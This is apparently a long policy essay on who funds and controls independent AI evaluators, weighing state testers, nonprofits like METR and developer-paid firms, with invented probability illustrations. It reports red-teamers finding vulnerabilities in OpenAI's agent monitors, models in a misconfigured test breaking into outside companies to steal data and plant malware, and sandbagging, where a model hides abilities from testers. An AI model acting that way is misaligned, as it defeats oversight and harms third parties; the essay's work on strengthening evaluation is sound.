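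Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had supposedly already promised. The three had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, and OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration on safety. They have an obvious grievance, but the published terms support their complaint. The dismissals, justified or not, may make remaining employees careful about what they tell an evaluator.

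Limited access can still produce useful results. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agreements should produce more findings of this kind, but are less likely to reveal whether managers ignored a warning or broke a promise, because evaluators would need to follow internal decisions to find that out.

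### Who pays for the embedded evaluators

Donors pay for METR's part of this work, since METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company, for instance by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

A commercial evaluator probably could not meet that condition. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting group Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations and adversarial testing, which a commercial firm is unlikely to do for free. Neither Anthropic nor Faculty appears to have published a fee. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, which is a good reason to publish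 the fee.

OpenAI is more open about paying for tests. In its account of its testing programme, the company describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". According to a summary of OpenAI's terms by the marketing blog Stan Ventures, it compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties the payment to favourable results. It is unclear whether the November agreements follow this pattern. Two evaluators in the same programme could therefore be paid by different parties, and readers should know which report the developer paid for.

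### What happens when a company pays its own examiner

A well-known warning comes from financial auditing, where in the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, Andersen ignored signs of fraud to protect this business. Enron's collapse then destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. The article adds that studies have found such incentives systematically bias audit results in management's favour, even without outright fraud.

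After Enron, American law barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The ban was meant to limit conflicts of interest, but some remain because the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Limiting such conflicts is harder in AI, because evaluators lack the detailed common standards that accountants have. Listed companies also have to be audited, whereas a frontier developer that dislikes its evaluator can usually hire a different one or none at all.

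Even a developer that pays an evaluator the same fee whatever it finds has power over it. The developer decides whether to hire the evaluator again, and the evaluator's staff may hope to work for the developer one day. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Nonprofits face this pressure too, but a commercial firm that offends a developer can lose its income as well as its access.

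Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises this problem sharply. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that may one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it. thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. OpenAI may benefit greatly from such work, but the public should treat it as help for OpenAI rather than as an outside check.

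In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In July it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research* page. Neither fact shows that Apollo charges developers for evaluations, but donors can no longer assume that it is a charity, and should ask what share of its income comes from the companies it assesses.

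Irregular is a commercial security firm that tests models for developers. OpenAI calls it an external testing partner and disclosed that a set-up error had let models reach the public internet during Irregular's hacking tests, which were meant to run in isolation. In a worse incident at Anthropic, a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. They stole data in one case and planted malware in another (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*). Nobody noticed at the time, and Anthropic found out months later when it reviewed its records.

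These mistakes don't show that paid evaluators are more careless than others. AISI, which takes no fees from developers, deliberately gave its agents open internet access and also failed to notice the consequences for days. But a state tester has to account for its failures to ministers and Parliament, whereas a contractor has little reason to publicise an error that would also embarrass its client.

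### Laws that create customers for audits

The Illinois audit law, SB 315, will make outside audits mandatory rather than voluntary for large developers from 2028. Under California's voluntary scheme, SB 813, demand will depend on whether developers benefit from using an officially designated verifier, perhaps in their dealings with customers or insurers.

When the law requires a company to be audited, the company normally pays the auditor. This would be true under the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's federal bill, which would have licensed auditors judge whether a developer's safety framework kept catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms and those with obvious conflicts of interest. But if the developer may choose freely among licensed firms, it can still look for the most lenient one, just as banks looked for generous rating agencies. The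 US centre would have to catch auditors who were too lenient, which would strain its small budget.

Freedman and Hadfield support the bill partly because it would create a market. They expect steady demand to draw engineers, security researchers, auditors and eventually insurers into the field. They name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the big audit firms among those that already have much of the expertise, and argue that the field doesn't lack talent. Barnes, who hires such people, says talent is METR's main problem. Both may be right, since the audit firms have many people who can check whether a company followed its procedures, but probably few who can tell whether a model learned to deceive during training.

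Insurers could eventually be better customers for audits than developers, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster wants to know about the risks before it sells the policy. But Freedman and Hadfield note that insurers have no trusted outside assessments to help them price the risk. Tech Policy Press adds that a catastrophe could affect many parties at once, which makes it much harder to insure than a car accident. Because of these obstacles, someone else will have to pay for the first honest audits.

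### Separating the payment from the choice of evaluator

Under the pooled fund proposed in Tech Policy Press, companies would not choose their own evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in July 2025 meant about $10 million to $50 million. Five developers would together contribute $50 million to $250 million, at least five times the US centre's annual budget.

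An assessor could then criticise one developer without losing the fund as a customer. But if contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes several reports can stop paying, and the others may follow. Under the proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, would help start the fund, which would give the companies early influence over it. The fund would also have no right to enter a company, so a developer could turn away the fund's assessor. A law could make both the contributions and the access compulsory. Illinois, for example, could let an independent body assign auditors to developers instead of leaving the choice to the companies.

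The proposal would also rotate assessors after a set period, as British listed companies must rotate their auditors. Rotation limits how close assessors get to the developer, but it would lose a lot of knowledge. METR's six people may need months to learn where Anthropic keeps its records and which ones matter. Rotating individuals while keeping the same organisation would be a compromise, but it requires a larger staff than METR has.

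In an essay written after his critique of the evaluation field, Leicht makes a different proposal. He wants the US government to secure access to developers for independent evaluators, both for investigations after incidents and for permanent oversight. He argues that the government lacks the expertise to do this work itself. Agencies are also fighting over who controls AI policy, he says, and an outside evaluator could work for whichever one wins. He also thinks developers' staff would talk more freely to people from METR than to the NSA, and that putting government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

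Leicht's proposal, like the British committee's plan, would help nonprofits by strengthening the state. He doubts that Congress will act soon, so he suggests that the White House tell developers what it wants, by telephone if necessary. He admits that this is objectionable and that evaluators who know developers well may become too friendly with them, but he expects evaluators to become more demanding once developers can no longer refuse them.

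The plan would probably improve access quickly but make evaluators less independent. This year the White House stopped the US centre from publishing model assessments and reportedly asked developers to withhold models from British testers. An evaluator that gained access through a White House phone call could lose it the same way. Its government contracts might also restrict what it could publish. A statutory right to access models and publish findings would be safer than an informal arrangement. Leicht would also prefer legislation if he thought it could pass in time.

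### What fees would not pay for

Fees from developers will probably replace some donations. Once Illinois requires annual audits, commercial firms will have a reason to offer them, and a donor who pays for a routine audit will mostly be saving a wealthy company money. The same applies to standard tests that a developer already buys. METR's donors, however, will have to keep paying even for work that other evaluators would do for a fee.

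But in a market, evaluators are paid to answer the questions their customers want answered. OpenAI kept the effectiveness of its safeguards out of METR's Hugging Face investigation, and the November assessments do not cover whether the company keeps its safety promises. Lawmakers could require developers to pay for answers to such questions. Without a law, a company is unlikely to pay someone to investigate whether its managers ignored a warning, and even a pooled fund might avoid the subject if the companies helped set its priorities.

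New methods are also hard to sell, because developers can't order a test that doesn't exist yet. In January 2025, when evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release, METR published a post arguing that models could be dangerous before they were released. The Hugging Face attack confirmed this 18 months later. METR also published its proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the outside investigation. Donations had paid for much of this thinking before any developer asked for it.

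Evaluators need checking too, and it is not obvious who would pay for much of that work. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. A developer might well pay for a better check on METR's security, because its own secrets are at stake. It has much less reason to pay to find out whether METR is too friendly to developers. A donor could fund that work, preferably one who doesn't also fund METR.

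## What the cases show when set side by side

The table compares six kinds of independent checker as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Checker | Source of money | Power to compel | Access to secret knowledge | Freedom to publish | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British taxes | None | Government secrets, through British security agencies | Partial; withholds sensitive findings | Developers, British ministers and, indirectly, the White House |
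| US centre | American taxes, about $10 million a year | None | Government secrets, through classified tests | Almost none on new American models since June 2026 | The White House, Congress, developers |
| NSA-led tests | Existing American agency budgets | None in law, but strong political pressure | The most government secrets of the six | None in practice | The White House, developers |
| EU AI Office | EU budget | Yes, with fines; no forced access so far | Company secrets, on demand | Limited by business secrecy | The Commission's leadership, EU lawmakers and, indirectly, the White House |
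| METR | Donations, small government payments, free model access | None | Some company secrets | Wide, apart from developers' redactions | Developers, donors |
| Developer-paid evaluators | Fees or computing credits from developers | None | Some company secrets | Varies by contract | The developer that pays |

Checkers with access to government secrets are rarely free to publish. This is roughly as expected, because whoever shares a secret sets conditions on its use.

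The White House appears in four rows. It gives orders to both American bodies, and it can pressure the American companies whose models the British and European bodies need. It could pressure the companies that host METR in the same way, though nobody has reported that it has.

The NSA-led tests are also less open than a table can show. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the order behind them doesn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and outsiders can't use freedom of information requests to get the benchmark or the results. The usual ways of discovering serious errors in the tests would therefore not work.

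### How much a second checker adds

The benefit of a second checker is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second succeeds when the first has failed. A nonprofit may succeed half the time overall but almost never when the state tester has failed. Similarly, two emergency pumps on the same power line will both stop if the line fails, however reliable each pump is.

Suppose a new AI model has a serious flaw. A tester succeeds if it finds the flaw and the public learns of it in time to matter. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the state tester fails 40% of the time and the nonprofit 50%.

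If a government institute misses a flaw in 40% of cases, a nonprofit misses it in 50%, and their failures are independent, both miss it in 20% of cases. Adding the nonprofit therefore reduces the share of cases in which the flaw stays hidden from 40% to 20%.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases the developer refuses access to both. In the other 80%, the state tester fails 25% of the time and the nonprofit 37.5% of the time, independently of each other. Each tester's overall record is the same as before:

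- State tester: 20% + (80% × 25%) = 40%
- Nonprofit: 20% + (80% × 37.5%) = 50%

But both now fail in 20% + (80% × 25% × 37.5%) = 27.5% of cases, so the nonprofit adds only 12.5 points. The common-cause failure removes more than a third of the nonprofit's value, which a donor looking at the two records separately would not notice. If refusals accounted for all of the state tester's failures, the nonprofit would add nothing.

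Finally, suppose that politics silences only the state tester in 30% of the cases where the developer has not refused. The state tester now fails in 20% + 80% × (30% + 70% × 25%) = 58% of cases. Both testers fail in 34.25%, so the nonprofit adds 23.75 percentage points. Even though the developer still shuts out both testers in a fifth of cases, the nonprofit adds more than it did when the failures were independent, because the state tester now fails more often. The public is worse off, because somebody reveals the flaw in about 66% of cases, down from 72.5%.

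A donor therefore needs to know why a state tester fails as well as how often, because some failures affect only that tester and others affect privately funded testers too. The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing affected only the US centre, as far as anyone knows. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos 5.1 inside the United States shut out every British tester, however it was funded.

The last result also depends on what counts as failure. The US centre kept testing after June and presumably told developers what it found. If a donor only wants the developer to hear about a flaw, the silencing can be ignored and the result returns to 12.5 points.

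Assuming that the two testers fail independently whenever both have access is optimistic, because they may run their tests on the same software, AISI's Inspect, and hire from the same few companies. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, also mentions sandbagging, in which an AI model hides an ability during a test. A model that can hide an ability from one tester can probably hide it from another that uses similar methods. A donor therefore gets more from funding an evaluator that works differently from the state tester than from funding one that repeats its methods with a smaller budget.

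### Cost, false alarms and disagreement

These calculations leave out several things a donor would care about, starting with how many staff the work requires. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits need up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat. At that rate, METR's 35 or so employees, some of whom are not researchers, could handle two or three such threats at a time. The 12.5 points apply only to flaws that the second checker looks for, so a small evaluator has to choose carefully what to look for.

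False alarms could matter even more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five in every hundred new models have a serious flaw and that each tester wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. In the case where a developer sometimes refuses both testers, the nonprofit would reveal about 0.6 additional flaws per hundred models and raise between four and five additional false alarms, or roughly seven false alarms for each additional flaw.

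Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the stakes. A false alarm may delay a product by some weeks and make people less willing to listen to the next warning, while a missed flaw could help somebody release a pathogen. Seven to one may well be acceptable for a risk that severe, but it would be hard to defend for a model that is occasionally rude. A second tester can also reduce false alarms if it repeats the first tester's work and gets a different result.

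Two testers may also contradict each other. The calculation counts a success whenever either reports the flaw, but the public may hear one warning and one reassurance, and the developer will quote the reassurance. Other researchers can settle the dispute only if both testers have documented their methods. Thurnherr and colleagues include this among their criteria for outside evaluators, asking whether a public body could verify that a test works before relying on it. Secret state tests fail this criterion because outsiders cannot compare them with anything else.

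### Whether donations displace public money and staff

A finance minister who sees donors paying for METR may decide that taxpayers needn't pay for the same thing. Economists call this crowding out, and there is little evidence on whether it happens in AI testing. The US centre's appropriation stayed flat while donations grew. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, for example, lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025, and the same donor's grant in October 2026 was well over twice as large. But nobody has shown that donations kept the centre's budget flat.

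With the invented numbers, moderate crowding out would reduce the benefit of a donation but not eliminate it. Suppose the developer refuses both testers 20% of the time, and the government responds to the donation by cutting the state tester's budget. If the cut raised the state tester's failure rate in the remaining cases from 25% to 40%, the donation would still produce a net gain of 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 without the cut. The gain would disappear only if that failure rate rose to about 67%.

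A nonprofit can't make up for lost classified tests, so treating government and nonprofit testers as interchangeable gives donors too much credit. If a government closed its biological weapons team because METR existed, the public would lose testing that no grant could replace.

Funders who follow other funders worry too little about competition for staff, because a grant looks like new money. The number of people who can test a frontier model grows slowly, and a new grant may only move some of them from one employer to another. AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, while METR has been advertising very high salaries. If METR hired five testers from AISI, AISI would lose about 5% of its technical staff and METR would grow by about a seventh, but the total amount of testing would not increase. The five testers would have left a body with access to government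 secrets for one with more freedom to publish.

Funding a new evaluator could still be worthwhile if the state tester can't publish, but it wouldn't be pure gain. Staff move between nonprofits as well as between nonprofits and governments. METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood Research, among its technical staff. If he has changed employers, two organisations that worked on that investigation have become slightly less separate.

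Governments also lose staff through their own behaviour. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Collin Burns gave up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country to run the US centre, but the White House removed him within days. His removal may discourage others from making similar sacrifices. For people who leave government after such an episode, a nonprofit may be the only place to continue testing without joining a developer, and without that option they might leave public-interest work altogether.

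The shortage looks severe compared with other industries. Stein and colleagues scaled the staff of American bodies that inspect several risky industries to the size of the American AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. This gave 1,250 to 2,000 people based on nuclear cybersecurity, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. They call these rough first estimates and conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction like the US may need hundreds of auditors. AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so state and donor-funded testers could both grow a great deal before the field had too many people.

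METR may now need talent more than money, but this may not be true of smaller evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that "the problem, as always, is money", according to *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Grants for training researchers, or for hiring them from universities and developers, avoid most of the harm to state bodies. Temporary government postings would also help, if a nonprofit kept a researcher's job open for the two years they were away.

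### Who should develop and run which tests

Experts are so few that duplicating work wastes their time, and the two Oxford papers offer criteria for dividing the work. Stein and colleagues split every audit into three jobs that different bodies can do: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Thurnherr and colleagues deal mainly with the first job. They first ask who can develop a given test, which depends on expertise, security clearances, money and access to the AI model. They then ask which of those bodies would be fastest, which are independent enough given the seriousness of the risk, and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

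They apply this to three examples:

- **Instructions for advanced biological weapons:** a state institute should develop the test itself, because the work may need classified information and deep access to the model.
- **Help with biological knowledge that is already public:** governments should fund several outside groups, which could compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Governments might also require developers to produce tests that others can verify.
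- **Hacking tests that treat the model as a closed box:** outside groups should again do much of the work, because it doesn't require extensive access and much of the information is unclassified.

According to the memo, much biological testing doesn't need a clearance, since a test can measure how well a model helps someone troubleshoot a laboratory method without using secret information. This second example is important for donors, who might assume that all biological testing needs a clearance. One coauthor leads AI work at SecureBio, which could gain from the memo's conclusion, but another works at AISI, so both sides of the division contributed to it.

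The memo's hacking example is less convincing now. AISI needed five months of specialist work to build its hardest cyber range. Cost is one of the memo's criteria, and the state is better placed to build a test that expensive. Nonprofits can still write smaller tests, including ones for weaknesses that the big simulations miss.

It is harder to decide who should run tests for deception and unrequested attacks. These tests seldom need classified information, which favours a nonprofit. But Thurnherr and colleagues say that deception is difficult to assess without looking at a model's inner workings. Stein and colleagues would give tests requiring that much access to public bodies or auditors they appoint. An appointed auditor need not be part of the government, so a government could appoint METR, secure its access and leave donors to pay for the work.

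A nonprofit and a state tester can also share a test. Stein and colleagues advise evaluators to develop methods on openly available models and then transfer them to closed ones. A nonprofit could write a test in public, and the US centre could add classified questions and run it on an unreleased model. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre has been working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods work well, developers would have less reason to refuse outsiders access.

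But sharing can create new common-cause failures. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a plan under which developers could test a model once with Scale and share the results with a network of state institutes "if desired". This would save a lot of repeated work, but one faulty test would mislead every institute that relied on it. Because sharing would be optional, a developer could also keep a bad result to itself.

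Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that state institutes negotiate access on behalf of nonprofits. This would help a small nonprofit with no influence over a developer, but a dispute between the institute and the developer would then shut out the nonprofit as well as the institute. A nonprofit that wants to be a useful backup should keep its own agreement with the developer even if the state offers to negotiate for it.

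### What donors would best fund under three conditions

The first condition is a strong and open state tester. AISI comes closest in an ordinary month, although it still withholds a good deal. On the risks such a tester covers, a nonprofit can add only the flaws the tester misses. If the tester misses one flaw in ten, even a perfect nonprofit raises the detection rate by only 10 percentage points. A donor would do better to fund work on subjects the state has dropped, such as class and sex bias in Britain, and on methods too speculative for a government programme. Somebody also has to check the state tester's own work, as METR is due to do with AISI's July incident. Repeating the state's routine tests should be a low priority, except for a few important results that need replication.

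When the state tester is strong but secret, as the NSA appears to be, the best donation produces public evidence. A nonprofit could compare developers' safety claims with tests that anyone can read, and could test open-weight models without asking permission. It shouldn't try to reproduce the classified work. Leicht suggests turning some evaluators into federally funded research centres, which would give them more room to work on national security. That might improve the government's tests, but donors who want public knowledge should be wary, because an evaluator could gain access to secrets and lose the right to publish.

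Under this condition, a little campaigning might also achieve a lot. Campaigners could demand what Hickok lists as missing from the order, beginning with an unclassified summary for Congress. The summary could give the number of models tested and the number that crossed the threshold without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

Donors can add the most by funding nonprofit testers where the state tester is weak, provided that developers give the nonprofits access. General testing of dangerous abilities is then worth funding. Leicht argues that one organisation isn't enough, because neither the government nor the public should depend on a single group never making a mistake. He thinks METR comes closest to doing the whole job, Apollo Research is getting there, and the others do narrower work. Funding a second or third capable evaluator would therefore probably add more than another large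 grant to METR.

A weak state tester is also the easiest to damage by hiring away its staff. Donors could pay nonprofits to build tests it can use, or to train people who later join it. They could also campaign for a bigger budget, such as the extra $10 million a year for the US centre in Obernolte's bill. If a $1 million campaign raised the chance of that increase by ten percentage points, it would produce an expected $1 million of public money for each year the increase lasted.

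### Spending on campaigns for a right of access

Donors could fund a campaign for a statutory power of access instead of paying for tests. In the invented case where the developer refuses both testers 20% of the time, a law that ended refusals to the state tester would cut its failures from 40% to 25%. On this rough comparison, the gain of 15 points is slightly more than the 12.5 points that the nonprofit adds.

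The comparison favours the campaign more than this suggests, because a law stays in force while testing needs new funding every year. If a campaign cost as much as one year of the nonprofit's work and the resulting law lasted ten years, the campaign would break even with about an 8% chance of causing the law to pass. The law's overall chance of passing would be higher, since it might pass without the campaign. An 8% chance of causing it to pass seems plausible in Britain, where a committee of MPs has already asked for such a law, but optimistic in the current US Congress.

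A law wouldn't make the nonprofit redundant either. If it gave access only to the state tester, the nonprofit would still add 12.5 points, because the state tester would gain access in exactly the cases where the nonprofit had none. If the law also covered the nonprofit, its contribution would rise to about 15.6 points. A donor who can afford both would get more from funding them together than from funding either alone.

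The main argument against relying on campaigns is that they are slow. Developers release new models every few months, so a law that takes three years to pass comes too late for the models released in the meantime. An American export ban would also probably override a foreign right of access. And a state tester with every legal power may still not publish its findings, so a donor who wants public evidence should ask that the same law require publication.

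A campaign may also have to make concessions to win. In October 2025 Leicht and the policy writer Dean Ball urged safety advocates to accept broad federal limits on state AI laws in exchange for federal regulation of frontier AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued for a smaller bargain, in which Congress would require transparency, formally authorise the US centre and perhaps set up a testing regime, but would override state laws only on those subjects. Even the smaller bargain could cancel the audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Whether that would be a good trade depends on the strength of the federal testing regime, which Transformer included only as a possibility.

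Evaluators are badly placed to run these campaigns themselves, because lobbying for their own right of access gives opponents an easy reason to doubt their results. Leicht says that people with connections to the administration should make the case instead. It would also help if different donors funded the tests and the lobbying, but the field has so few large funders that separate donors may be almost as hard to find as testers.
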